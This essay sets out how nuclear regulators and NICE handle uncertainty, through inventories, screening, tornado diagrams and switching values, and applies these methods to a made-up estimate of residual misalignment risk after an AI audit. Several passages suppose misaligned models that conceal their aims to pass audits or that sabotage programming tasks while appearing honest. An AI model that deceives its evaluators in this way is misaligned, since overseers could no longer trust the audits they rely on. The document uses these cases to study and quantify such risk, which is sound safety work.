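# Sensitivity analysis in nuclear, engineering and health-economic risk assessment as precedent for AI safety cases

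## What an uncertainty report is for, and the example used throughout

Sensitivity analysis means recomputing a result with different inputs or assumptions to see how much the result, and any decision based on it, depends on them. Engineers, nuclear regulators and health economists have used it for decades on estimates that nobody can check directly, such as how often a reactor core will be damaged or how much health benefit a new drug will provide for its price. Decision-makers should receive an account of the uncertainty with each such estimate, and regulators have gradually worked out what they want that account to include.

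Developers of advanced AI models face a similar task. Before releasing a model, they may audit it, which means testing and inspecting it for signs of misalignment (aims they did not intend). An audit that finds nothing wrong lowers the risk of serious harm from a misaligned model but does not remove it. The risk that remains is called the residual misalignment risk. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that using every available safety measure does not in itself make this risk acceptable, and that it is acceptable only if it is limited and justified and its assessment stays open to revision. To show that the risk is limited, a developer will eventually have to estimate its size and explain how uncertain the estimate is.

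### Why one figure is not enough

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) made the classic argument against reporting a single number in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Multiplying each likelihood by its consequence and summing the products gives a single expected loss, which can be the same for a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance. They preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much.

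Someone then invariably asks how confident the analyst is in the curve. To make sense of the question, Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, which one would count if the same situation occurred many times, from probability, which is a degree of belief. An analyst who does not know the frequency of an accident can still give a probability distribution for it and report, for instance, 90% confidence that it lies below some value. The single curve then becomes a family of curves. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that one can reduce the family to a number again, but only with "a great loss of information".

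Regulators usually need to know more than the expected value. A correct mean may be all that matters to someone who must choose once, now, with no prospect of learning more, but regulators are rarely in that position. They can ask for more data, attach conditions or wait, and the sensible course depends on what is uncertain and whether evidence could reduce it. They also have to judge whether the applicant got the mean right. Still, most decisions are yes or no, and an expected value is often enough to make them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear plants, relies heavily on averages. According to Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, many of its numerical criteria apply to the mean of the uncertainty distribution.

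England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on the treatments that the National Health Service (NHS) should fund, defines decision uncertainty as the probability that the decision would change if the true cost-effectiveness of each treatment were known (NICE, 2022). Its committees weigh the likelihood of a wrong decision against the consequences for patients and the NHS, and they are normally more cautious when they are less certain. An estimate far below the limit with a wide spread can have the same chance of error as one close to the limit with a narrow spread, so a committee cannot judge that chance from the central estimate alone.

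### Who writes the report and who checks it

In the nuclear case the applicant is the licensee, the company licensed to run the plant. It may want to inspect its pipes less often, or to keep a safety system out of service for longer during repairs. Either would change the plant's licensing basis, the set of requirements and commitments under which it operates. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) is the guide for requests to make such changes, and was still the latest revision in the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* list of February 2026. It makes the licensee responsible for justifying its risk assessment approach, methods and data.

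The main evidence is usually a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident scenarios and estimates their frequencies and consequences. Analysts start from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and trace the equipment failures and human errors that could follow. They add up the frequencies of the scenarios that damage the reactor core to get the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. The NRC uses CDF as a stand-in for an individual's risk of dying from cancer years after an accident, which is harder to calculate.

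According to Drouin and colleagues, the licensee identifies the uncertainties and works out whether they could change how the results compare with the NRC's guidelines. NRC staff then decide whether the licensee's process was acceptable. They can formally request more information, and they generally expect more justification the closer a result is to the limit.

Health technology appraisal, the official assessment of whether a treatment's benefits justify its cost to a health service, uses a different unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A QALY combines length and quality of life. Analysts multiply the time a patient spends in each state of health by a score for that state, so four years at a score of 0.5 count as two QALYs. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost per extra QALY compared with the alternative treatment. A drug that costs £15,000 more than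 the alternative and yields half a QALY more has an ICER of £30,000 per QALY.

When NICE appraises a single new medicine, the company that makes it must supply a systematic review of the evidence and an economic evaluation. If the company submits a working computer model, it must give NICE access to the code. An independent academic team, the external assessment group, then critiques the submission and may change the company's model and rerun it. A separate standing committee, with members from the NHS, universities, industry and the public, makes the recommendation. A positive recommendation matters greatly to the company because NHS bodies must then fund the treatment, normally within three months.

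The NRC both reviews and decides, while NICE gives the two jobs to different people. But in both systems, the party that gains from a favourable decision writes the uncertainty report, and it knows the plant or drug better than the reviewer. The report therefore has to let a sceptical outsider find the weak points.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are already common in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence much like the two above, in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. The system is presumed unsafe at the start, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

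Critics have long complained that safety cases create false assurance, since an adequate one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They also note that AI developers and regulators have yet to build the capacity to review them. An estimate of residual misalignment risk would be one piece of evidence in such a case. Because there are few experienced reviewers to catch a mistake, it matters a lot that the developer states its doubts openly.

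### The kinds of uncertainty

Nuclear analysts first distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the system and would remain however much they learned, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that evidence could in principle reduce. Suppose a standby pump sometimes fails to start. Whether it will start tomorrow is an aleatory uncertainty. If the engineers cannot tell whether it fails once in a thousand attempts or once in three hundred, that uncertainty is epistemic, and further tests would narrow it. A PRA already expresses aleatory uncertainty through the frequencies of its scenarios, so Drouin and colleagues concentrate on epistemic uncertainty, which they divide into three types.

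Parameter uncertainty is doubt about an input's value. Serious failures are rare, so analysts may have only a handful of events from which to estimate a failure rate. Model uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model, where experts disagree about which of several approaches to use. A standard nuclear example is how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave after their cooling stops. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about what the model leaves out. Some omissions are known, as when a plant has no earthquake analysis, but no calculation can deal directly with the unknown ones. The NRC guards against those with safety margins, several layers of protection and monitoring of the plant's performance.

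The first two categories overlap, because a different parameter value can amount to a slightly different model. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the categories separate for the practical reason that analysts tend to handle them differently. Analysts can usually describe doubt about a parameter with a probability distribution. For doubt about the form of the model, they more often rerun the calculation under another assumption and see what changes.

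NICE classifies uncertainty slightly differently. Its "structural" uncertainty corresponds to model uncertainty, but it separates doubt about which data source to use from doubt about how precise the chosen source's estimate is. This distinction is also useful outside medicine, because a large study of the wrong population gives a narrow interval around the wrong value.

### A model that passes its audit

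In a small example that applies these ideas to AI, a developer has trained a model that has passed an alignment audit. All the numbers are fictitious and were chosen for easy arithmetic. In the table, a "sound" model is one that is not misaligned.

| Input | Meaning | Base value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Prior probability, before the audit, that the model is misaligned | 0.1 | 0.01–0.5 |
| m | Chance that the audit misses a misaligned model | 0.2 | 0.05–0.6 |
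| f | Chance that a sound model fails the audit | 0.05 | 0.01–0.2 |
| h | Chance that an undetected misaligned model causes serious harm | 0.01 | 0.001–0.1 |

A model can pass in two ways. It can be misaligned and escape detection, with probability pm, or it can be sound and pass correctly, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a model which passed is misaligned: the first of these probabilities divided by the sum of both. Multiplying by h gives the residual risk R:

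R = h × pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Of 1,000 such models at the base values, 100 are misaligned, and the audit misses 20 of them. The other 900 are sound, and 855 of those pass. So 875 models pass, of which 20, or 2.3%, are misaligned. One in a hundred undetected misaligned models causes serious harm, so R = 0.023 × 0.01 = 2.3×10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 4,400.

Expressing the same calculation in odds isolates the audit's contribution. A pass multiplies the odds of misalignment by m / (1 − f), which is 0.21 at the base values, so the odds fall from 1:9 to about 1:43. If m equalled 1 − f, misaligned and sound models would pass equally often and a pass would carry no information. The false-alarm rate f belongs in a safety estimate because an audit that fails many sound models leaves a larger share of misaligned ones among those that pass.

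This short formula involves every kind of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the prior p is purely epistemic, since this particular model either is misaligned or is not. The terms m and f are frequencies, which the developer could estimate by auditing many models it already knew to be misaligned or sound. Uncertainty about h comes partly from chance, which determines the situations the model meets, and partly from ignorance about what it would do in them. Using a single m for every form of misalignment introduces model uncertainty, because some forms may be much harder to detect than others. The formula also has no term for a sound model that becomes misaligned through later training, which is a gap in completeness.

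The last part of the example is an acceptance line, the value of the risk measure against which a regulator or developer compares the estimate. Here it is 10⁻³ for the whole period in which the model is in use. Like the other numbers, it is made up and is not a proposal. Buhl and colleagues chose a far stricter line, in different units, for an illustrative safety case: a probability below 10⁻⁷ per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Kaplan and Garrick would object to any line used alone, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on the benefits that come with it and on the alternatives, which an actual decision would have to take into account.

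With the line at 10⁻³, the base case passes by a factor of a little over four. Without the audit it would have no margin, since p × h is exactly 10⁻³. All of the apparent safety margin comes from the audit, and hence from the values the developer assigned to m and f.

Those values could rest on very different evidence. Suppose the developer estimated m by running the audit on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. If the audit missed 40 out of 200, a standard 95% confidence interval for m runs from about 0.15 to 0.26. If it missed 1 out of 5, the interval runs from below 0.01 to about 0.72. The best estimate is 0.2 in both cases, so the developer would report the same R. The value of h may come from somebody's judgement, with no trials behind it. Before relying on the figure 2.3×10⁻⁴, a reader therefore needs to know how uncertain its inputs are.

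## Listing what is uncertain, inside the model and outside it

Before calculating how much an estimate could change, analysts need a list of everything that could change it. A sensitivity analysis covers only the assumptions that someone thought to vary, and a scenario missing from the model adds nothing to the result, however wide the ranges on the other inputs. Drouin and colleagues usually begin with what the model leaves out and then consider its parameters and form, although they expect analysts to repeat the process.

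Analysts have often skimped on this step. In *Challenges in Risk Informed Decision Making*, the Swedish risk consultants Sparre and Authén (2019) wrote that the nuclear industry had often ignored model and completeness uncertainty, largely for lack of time, budget or routines. Analysts typically noted uncertainties in various parts of the plant's documentation without ranking them, and at best used engineering judgement to decide which to test. As a result, nobody could be sure that the tests had covered the most important assumptions.

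### Building the inventory

Drouin and colleagues ask analysts to review each step of building the PRA for places where they had to fill a gap with an assumption. The US standard for PRAs divides the work into many requirements, which can serve as a checklist. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry, publishes generic lists of uncertain assumptions, but analysts must still look for any that are specific to their plant.

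An assumption goes on the list if there was no consensus on what to assume and a different credible choice would change the PRA. A typical entry is how long a plant's batteries last after the plant loses other power. That depends partly on how quickly the operators switch off non-essential equipment, and an analyst with no data on this has to assume a time.

The analyst then keeps the entries that bear on the decision. Suppose a licensee wants to keep an emergency diesel generator out of service for longer during repairs. The generator matters only when the plant loses power from the grid, so the analyst can set aside assumptions about other accidents. But if the acceptance guidelines also require the plant's total CDF, assumptions from every part of the PRA become relevant.

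For each remaining entry, the analyst records four things:

- the part of the model it affects
- the approach or assumption used
- what an alternative would change, such as an event's probability or the number of pumps needed
- whether the choice is conservative, meaning that it makes the estimated risk higher than a realistic choice would

The last item is there because an assumption that is cautious for one purpose can give misleading results for another. Sparre and Authén describe a plant model in which one pump served several safety functions at different times after a power failure. To keep the model simple and cautious, its builders assumed that batteries never helped to start the standby pumps, since the batteries might be flat by then. This assumption usually had little effect on core damage frequency, but it gave unrealistic results when analysts used the model to compare the importance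 of the plant's power sources.

The analyst can take some entries off the list by using a consensus model, which is one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. For regulatory decisions, the NRC must also have used or accepted the model for that kind of application. The model's parameters remain uncertain. If two models thought to be consensus models give clearly different answers, neither qualifies, and the disagreement goes back on the list.

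The proposed change can itself add uncertainties to the list. For example, if a plant relaxes its special requirements for equipment of low safety importance, that equipment may become less reliable, and no accepted model predicts by how much.

Plants still being designed have no operating history and no building to walk through. Drouin and colleagues ask applicants to document each assumption that stands in for missing data and the basis for it. They also tell applicants to expect the regulator to hold them to those assumptions as the design progresses. A developer auditing an AI model before release is in much the same position, since nobody has yet seen how the model behaves in ordinary use.

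The Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden keeps its inventory of uncertainties in a database based on the NRC guidance. According to Sparre and Authén, each entry gives the type of uncertainty, how the analysts first dealt with it (for instance, by ignoring it or simplifying the model), and the estimated size and direction of its effect. Analysts rank the entries that remain after screening and run sensitivity analyses on the highest-ranked ones. When they use the PRA for a new decision, they add new entries and reclassify the relevant old ones, because an assumption that was harmless for one decision may matter for the next.

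### Deciding what can be left out

A PRA may omit something because no method exists for analysing it, because the analysts lacked the resources or thought it negligible, or because experts disagree about how to model it, as they do about ageing equipment and organisational failings. A licensee that knows of a gap can extend the PRA, narrow its request so that the gap does not matter, or try to show that the missing item is too small to affect the decision (screening).

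Analysts can rule out some hazards without calculation, such as an avalanche at a desert plant, a hazard too far away to reach the site, or one already covered under another heading. But Drouin and colleagues do not let analysts dismiss a hazard merely because the plant meets its design requirements, since a calculation might still show a core damage frequency too large to ignore. They also do not let analysts dismiss an accident simply because operators might be able to stop it.

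If an item remains after this stage, the analyst estimates its contribution, with as much caution as the case needs. A bounding analysis combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible frequency. For fires in a room, for example, the analyst might assume that every fire destroys all the equipment there and that sprinklers don't help. The analysis must cover the whole range of possibilities, so one that considers only pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches is not bounding if a smaller or larger break could be worse.

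A conservative analysis gives a higher risk than the best estimate would, but not necessarily the worst case. For example, the analyst might use a deliberately high probability of operator error, whereas a bounding analysis would assume that the operators always fail. Any part that is not conservative must at least be realistic, or optimism there could cancel out the caution elsewhere.

A realistic but limited analysis uses best estimates and adds detail only as needed. The analyst first checks whether the initiating event is rare enough to ignore. If it is not, the analyst looks at the individual accident sequences that follow from it.

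Bounding and conservative estimates are useful for showing that a risk is small, but they are a poor way to judge which contributors matter most at a plant, because they exaggerate some and can hide others.

Each of these analyses needs a threshold below which the item can be dropped. The table includes some of the examples Drouin and colleagues give. A "train" is one of several duplicate sets of safety equipment, and "internal events" are mostly failures that begin inside the plant.

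| Item | Limit for leaving it out | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Mean frequency below 10⁻⁶ per reactor per year and below 10% of the CDF from internal events | Core damage would require at least two trains to fail independently of the event |
| Initiating event | Mean frequency below 10⁻⁷ per reactor per year and below 1% of the CDF from internal events | The event does not bypass or breach the containment, or damage the core directly |
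| Initiating event | Mean frequency below 10⁻⁸ per year | None |
| Area of the plant, for fire | Mean CDF below 10⁻⁷ per year and large early releases of radioactivity below 10⁻⁸ per year | All omitted areas together contribute less than 5% of the CDF from fire |
| Accident sequence | Below 1% of the hazard's mean CDF | All omitted sequences together contribute less than 5% |

The 5% limit on the combined frequency of dropped accident sequences makes it harder for an analyst to drop a scenario by splitting it into small pieces. If a hazard such as flooding has a mean CDF of 10⁻⁵ per year, the limit for a single sequence is 1% of that, or 10⁻⁷, so a sequence with a frequency of 8×10⁻⁷ has to stay in the model. If the analyst split it into ten variants according to which valve failed, each would have a frequency of 8×10⁻⁸ and meet the 1% limit, but together they would make up 8% of the total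 and exceed the 5% limit. The cumulative limit takes precedence, so an analyst who exceeds it must lower the limit for individual sequences. An analyst who had dropped little else could still drop a sequence that contributes 3% of the total by splitting it into four.

Analysts also have to repeat the screening when the decision changes. They may reasonably ignore objects thrown by tornadoes when a plant has barriers against them, but not if the work under review involves temporarily moving a barrier.

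### Hazards that assessments missed

Fire is the classic example of a neglected hazard. On 22 March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the foam seal around some cables. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment. Systems meant to back each other up had cables running through the same space, so one fire could disable several of them.

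The Reactor Safety Study, the first full PRA of US commercial reactors, was nearly finished at the time. Its final version, published that October, dealt with fire mainly through a rough calculation based on the Browns Ferry accident. In that calculation, the potential for a significant release of radioactivity from such a fire was about a fifth of the potential from all the other causes analysed. Under the percentage limits above, a contributor that large would be far too large to leave out.

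TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, had considered tsunamis but underestimated how high they could be. For most of the decade before the accident, it planned for a maximum height of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated a height of up to 15.7 metres using a different assumption, drawn from a government assessment of where large earthquakes could occur off the coast. TEPCO treated the result as provisional and sought further study before building new defences. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the site and disabled most of its backup power, and three reactor cores melted.

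Listing tsunamis as a hazard would therefore not have been enough. The most important assumption to list was where the earthquake could start, because a credible alternative more than doubled the wave's height. Fukushima also drew attention to the pools that hold used fuel. Sparre and Authén note that analysts had historically put less effort into accidents in these pools, where operators would have hours before the water boiled and days before the fuel was exposed.

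### Changing the structure of the model

Some entries in the inventory concern how the parts of the model fit together, which can't be tested by changing an input's value. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps that each fail 1% of the time, independently. If one pump is enough to cool the core, the system fails only when both do, with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. If both are needed, it fails when either does, with probability about 0.02. The system's failure probability changes by a factor of about 200, although each pump's failure rate is the same in both cases.

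An analyst who is unsure how many pumps are needed has to change the model's logic and rerun the model. Other alternative assumptions may add new accident sequences or initiating events. Each credible version of the model gives its own core damage frequency (CDF), and Drouin and colleagues compare every one with the acceptance guideline. If any CDF comes close to or exceeds the guideline, the assumption is "key", and the licensee must address it.

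Rebuilding a large model takes a lot of work, but analysts can sometimes avoid it. If the uncertainty affects only the last steps of an accident, and the earlier steps are already rare enough to keep the plant within the guideline, the analyst does not need to analyze those last steps.

Assumptions that act on the same part of the model should be changed together. When a plant loses grid power, it can recover if the grid comes back or if operators repair the diesel generators. Many diesel generators need battery power to start, so the time available for repairs depends on how long the batteries last, which also depends on the operators. If the assumptions about all of these are too optimistic, the combined error in the risk estimate can be larger than the separate errors suggest, because each was supposed to make up for the failure of the others. For such a group of assumptions, Drouin and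 colleagues recommend changing the logic first and then the probabilities.

Another approach is to include several models in the calculation and weight each by how credible it seems. This produces a single distribution that reflects the doubt about the model. Nuclear analysts do not usually do this, but they have in a major study of severe accidents and in assessments of earthquake hazard.

NICE asks companies to document their structural assumptions and the evidence for them, and to run separate analyses of a representative range of plausible scenarios. An implausible scenario is useful only for showing that an uncertainty does not matter, as when the conclusion holds whether a procedure uses no resources or a great many. A company may instead average its models or assign probabilities to their assumptions, but it must explain the weights and any expert advice behind them. If it also doubts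 one of NICE's standard methods, it must present that analysis separately.

Presenting scenarios separately shows when the decision depends on the choice of model, but leaves the committee to judge how likely each scenario is. Averaging them makes that judgement explicit as weights, but the weights may rest on little more than opinion, and the average can hide a disagreement that more evidence could settle.

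### Survival beyond the end of a trial

The most common structural problem in health technology appraisal is that trials end before most of the benefits can be measured. A cancer trial may last two years, but NICE needs to know how much longer patients will live on average. Between 2011 and 2017, every cancer appraisal by NICE relied on extrapolation. According to *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data*, the evidence on effectiveness covered 2.9 years on average, and analysts extended it to 25.2 years.

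They do this by fitting a mathematical curve to the survival data and continuing it past the end of the trial. Each type of curve is based on a different assumption about the death rate. The exponential curve keeps it constant, the Weibull lets it rise or fall steadily, and the log-logistic can let it rise and then fall. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* (Latimer and Adler, 2022) shows that several curves can fit the same trial data well and still give very different average survival times.

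NICE's appraisal of nivolumab for a type of advanced lung cancer shows how much this can matter. The company's evidence came from a trial that compared nivolumab with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel in 272 patients, followed for 11 to 24 months. *Dynamic and Flexible Survival Models for Extrapolation of Relative Survival* (Kearns, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022) later reconstructed the dispute. The company used a log-logistic curve, in which the death rate kept falling after the trial, and estimated an average gain of 1.31 years of life and an ICER of £86,000 per QALY.

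The independent reviewers objected that the death rate eventually fell below that of the general population of the same age, which they considered "wholly implausible" for people with this disease. They used the trial data up to 40 weeks and an exponential curve after that, which reduced the gain to 0.64 years and raised the ICER to £132,000. The company responded by preventing the death rate from falling below that of the general population, which gave an ICER of £92,000. It also criticised the reviewers for ignoring both the early data and the downward trend in the death rate.

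After a year, only 30 patients in the docetaxel group were still being followed, too few to settle the matter. Kearns and colleagues fitted more flexible models that let the trend in the death rate change over time, and could not rule out a constant rate at any point. When they rebuilt the company's economic model and tried these and other extrapolations, the ICER ranged from about £88,000 to £143,000.

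Their figures also illustrate how averaging can hide a disagreement. In the rebuilt model, the company's original curve gave an extra cost of £65,470 for 0.74 extra QALYs, and the reviewers' approach gave £40,799 for 0.33. Weighting the two equally means averaging the costs and the QALYs separately and then dividing, which gives an ICER of about £99,000. Neither side had proposed that figure, and a reader who saw it alone would not know that the two sides disagreed about whether the death rate keeps falling.

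NICE's committee preferred the exponential curve for overall survival. With a discount on the drug's price, it considered £73,500 the most plausible ICER, compared with the company's £66,100. Nivolumab then entered the Cancer Drugs Fund, which pays for some treatments while more evidence is collected. NICE reported in its review that the new data showed an exponential extrapolation had underestimated how long patients lived without their disease getting worse. The best curve for overall survival was still in dispute, according to NICE's *Final appraisal document*. NICE eventually recommended the drug under a commercial agreement, on condition that treatment stopped after two years at most.

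In *Cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer amongst postmenopausal women*, the ICER for one screening method rose from £8,864 to £18,372 or £36,769, depending on the curves used. Latimer and Adler describe an appraisal of pembrolizumab for cancer of the oesophagus in which the committee found four approaches to extrapolation credible, and the least favourable gave twice the cost per QALY of the most favourable. They also warn that NICE rarely reviews its recommendations thoroughly outside the Cancer Drugs Fund, so many extrapolations go unchecked.

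Analysts can narrow the choice by asking whether a curve makes sense beyond the data. When NICE appraised tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for a blood cancer, predicted cure rates differed by 35 percentage points between models. The committee rejected the company's preferred model because its predicted cure rate exceeded the proportion of trial patients who had remained free of relapse and similar events. NICE now asks companies to compare extrapolations with outside data and clinical knowledge, and to consider scenarios in which the treatment's effect fades or stops.

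When several curves remain plausible, a company can run the model with each of them. *Cost-effectiveness of nivolumab plus ipilimumab versus lenvatinib or sorafenib*, an analysis of liver cancer treatment in China, kept five curves for each of two outcomes in each of two treatment groups and recalculated the ICER for all 625 combinations.

The choice of curve also affects how uncertain the result appears. With an exponential curve, the estimated death rate is the number of deaths divided by the total time for which patients were followed. After 100 deaths, its standard error is 10% of the estimate, and it is still 10% in the twentieth year, for which there are no data. *How Uncertain is the Survival Extrapolation?* (Kearns, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) compared seven standard curves on hypothetical data. The stated uncertainty in the ICER differed threefold between plausible curves, and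 it could differ even between curves with nearly identical best estimates. NICE accordingly warns that a curve whose uncertainty stays level or shrinks over time probably understates it.

### What the example's formula leaves out

The formula for residual misalignment risk has only four inputs, but the list of its uncertainties is already substantial. The table gives four entries and the direction in which each would bias R.

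| Assumption or omission | Part affected | Effect on R |
|---|---|---|
| All misaligned models are equally easy to detect and equally dangerous | m and h | Too low if the hardest to detect are also the most dangerous |
| A sound model stays sound after release | No term in the formula | Too low |
| The audit tests for the kind of misalignment that matters | m | Too low if it does not |
| Nobody monitors the model in use, if the developer assumed this when setting h | h | Too high if monitoring would prevent some harm |

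A mix of different kinds of misalignment can cause problems even when the averages are correct. Suppose 80 of the 100 misaligned models in every 1,000 are of a crude kind that the audit misses 5% of the time, and the other 20 conceal their aims well enough that the audit misses 80% of them. The audit then misses 4 of the crude models and 16 of the others. The total is 20, as in the base case, so m is still 0.2.

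Suppose a crude model has a 0.01 chance of causing serious harm and a concealed one has a 0.1 chance. The risk for a model that passes is (4 × 0.01 + 16 × 0.1) / 875, or about 1.9×10⁻³, nearly twice the acceptance line. A developer who averaged the chance of harm over all 100 misaligned models would get h = 0.028 and R = 6.4×10⁻⁴, and wrongly conclude that the model was acceptable. The correct h is the average over the 20 models that escape detection, which is 0.082.

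The risk estimate needs a new term for changes after deployment. A developer may train a released model further, or give it tools and a memory that alter its behaviour. If 5% of the 855 sound models that passed later became misaligned, they would add about 43 to the 20 that the audit missed. With h at 0.01 for all of them, R would rise to 7.2×10⁻⁴, about three times the base value. A bounding analysis cannot justify omitting this term, because if every sound model became misaligned, R would equal h, which is ten times the acceptance line. The developer would need evidence that such changes are rare, or could limit its claim to the period before the next round of training, as a nuclear licensee can.

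The audit may also test for the wrong thing. It might look for lies in conversation when the real danger is a model that is honest in conversation but sabotages long programming tasks. Such a model would pass about as often as a sound one, so a pass would be no evidence against this danger. If all the misaligned models were of this kind, R would return to its value before the audit, which equals the acceptance line. The developer could still report m = 0.2 with a narrow confidence interval if it had measured m on hundreds of models trained to lie.

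## Varying one input at a time: tornado diagrams and switching values

Once analysts have listed the uncertainties, they can measure how much each one matters. The simplest method is to change one input, keep the others at their base values and recompute the result. A tornado diagram shows the results for all the inputs in one chart.

### Building the diagram

The analyst chooses a low and a high value for each input, gives a reason for each choice, and computes the result at both. A horizontal bar for each input runs from one result to the other. The widest bar goes on top and the narrowest at the bottom, which gives the chart its funnel shape. A vertical line marks the base result, and a second can show the acceptance line.

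In the running example, h multiplies the rest of the formula, so moving it from 0.01 to 0.1 makes R ten times larger. Changing p means applying Bayes' theorem again. At p = 0.5, 500 of every 1,000 models are misaligned, and 100 of those pass the audit, as do 475 of the 500 sound ones. So 100 of the 575 passing models, or 17%, are misaligned, and R is 1.7×10⁻³. The table lists the bars in order of width.

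| Input | Range | R at the low end | R at the high end | Reaches the 10⁻³ line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h, chance of serious harm | 0.001–0.1 | 2.3×10⁻⁵ | 2.3×10⁻³ | Yes |
| p, prior probability of misalignment | 0.01–0.5 | 2.1×10⁻⁵ | 1.7×10⁻³ | Yes |
| m, chance of a miss | 0.05–0.6 | 5.8×10⁻⁵ | 6.6×10⁻⁴ | No |
| f, chance of a false alarm | 0.01–0.2 | 2.2×10⁻⁴ | 2.7×10⁻⁴ | No |

If these ranges are right, an error in h or p alone could change the decision, but an error in m or f alone would not, so the developer should look first for better evidence about h and p. A logarithmic scale suits this chart because on a linear scale the bars stretch far to the right of the base value and barely to the left, even though h can lower R by the same factor as it can raise it.

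Sometimes no bar in a tornado diagram reaches the decision threshold. *Cost-effectiveness of capivasertib plus abiraterone for PTEN-deficient metastatic hormone-sensitive prostate cancer*, a US study, measured net monetary benefit, which is the value of the extra QALYs at a chosen price minus the extra cost. At $150,000 per QALY, net benefit stayed below about −$800,000 whichever input the analysts varied, even with the drug's list price cut by 30%, so no plausible error in a single input would have made the treatment good value.

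### Switching values

A switching value is the value of an input at which the decision changes. The drug in the earlier ICER example costs £15,000 more than its alternative and adds half a QALY. If the limit is £35,000 per QALY, the drug stops being good value when the gain falls below 0.43 QALYs. NICE suggests this calculation, also called threshold analysis, for influential inputs that are highly uncertain, and asks how far the switching value is from the best estimate.

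With the acceptance line at 10⁻³, the switching values in the running example are:

- h = 0.044, a little over four times the base value
- p = 0.35, three and a half times the base value
- m = 0.95, nearly five times the base value
- f = 0.8, sixteen times the base value

The developer can calculate switching values without defending a range. This is an advantage for h, which may rest on judgement alone. Reviewers who could not say whether h is 0.005 or 0.02 may still be able to say whether it could be as high as 0.044.

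With the assumed p and h, the risk would still be acceptable if the audit missed 94% of misaligned models. At m = 0.95, misaligned and sound models pass equally often, so the audit provides no evidence and R is back at p × h, or 10⁻³. The same happens at f = 0.8, where only 20% of either kind pass. Both switching values therefore depend on p and h being right. If p were 0.2, the switching value for m would fall to 0.42, and if p were 0.5 it would be 0.11, which is below the audit's assumed miss rate.

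### Risk achievement worth

A nuclear PRA assigns probabilities to many basic events, which are individual equipment failures and human errors. Justifying a range for each one would take a long time, so Drouin and colleagues offer a cruder test that needs no ranges. The analyst sets an event's probability to 1 and recomputes the CDF. Dividing the new CDF by the base CDF gives the event's risk achievement worth.

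In one example, the base CDF is 3.0×10⁻⁵ per year and the highest acceptable CDF is 5.0×10⁻⁵, so the largest acceptable ratio is 5.0/3.0, or about 1.7. An event with a ratio of 1.2 could raise the CDF to at most 3.6×10⁻⁵, even if its probability were 1. Uncertainty about that probability alone therefore cannot change the decision, and the analyst can set it aside. Where the guideline also limits the increase in CDF from a proposed change, the analyst sets the event's probability to 1 in the models of the plant before and after the change and compares the results.

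If an event's ratio is above 1.7, the analyst finds the probability at which the CDF would reach the limit. Drouin and colleagues call this the "transitional" probability, and it is the nuclear equivalent of a switching value. Suppose an event has a base probability of 0.01 and a ratio of 3, so that certain failure would raise the CDF to 9.0×10⁻⁵. The CDF rises linearly with the probability of any one event, so it would reach the limit of 5.0×10⁻⁵ at a probability of about 0.34. If a realistic alternative model or data source would give a probability that high, the uncertainty matters to the decision. Otherwise, the licensee can argue that no credible model would give one that high.

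Applied to the running example, the same test allows a maximum ratio of 10⁻³ / 2.3×10⁻⁴, or about 4.4.

| Input set to 1 | R | Ratio to the base value |
|---|---|---|
| m | 1.05×10⁻³ | 4.6 |
| p | 0.01 | 44 |
| h | 0.023 | 100 |

All three exceed 4.4, m only barely, so the developer cannot set any of them aside. The test is less useful here than in a nuclear plant. A nuclear PRA adds up many accident scenarios, and most events affect only a few of them, whereas the formula for R describes a single scenario that every input affects. The developer therefore has to argue about whether the switching values are credible. An audit that caught 160 of 200 deliberately misaligned models makes m = 0.95 hard to believe, at least for misalignment of that kind. Ruling out h = 0.044 would take a different kind of evidence.

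### Choosing the ranges

The width of a bar depends on the range chosen for the input as well as on the model, and analysts have often chosen ranges badly. *Sensitivity analysis in economic evaluation* (Andronis, Barton and Bryan, 2009) examined 15 reports that independent academic teams had written for NICE. For cost inputs, eight reports used ranges with no clear basis, seven used arbitrary percentage changes, and only four drew on estimates from the literature. (A report could count in more than one group.) Only one of the 15 reports included a tornado diagram.

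Practice at NICE appears to have improved since. Taylor and Davis (2024), in *Tornado Diagrams Only Tell Us 5% of the Story*, found a one-way analysis in every recent appraisal they reviewed, usually with a tornado diagram. Most of the ranges came from standard errors or confidence intervals, and few were arbitrary.

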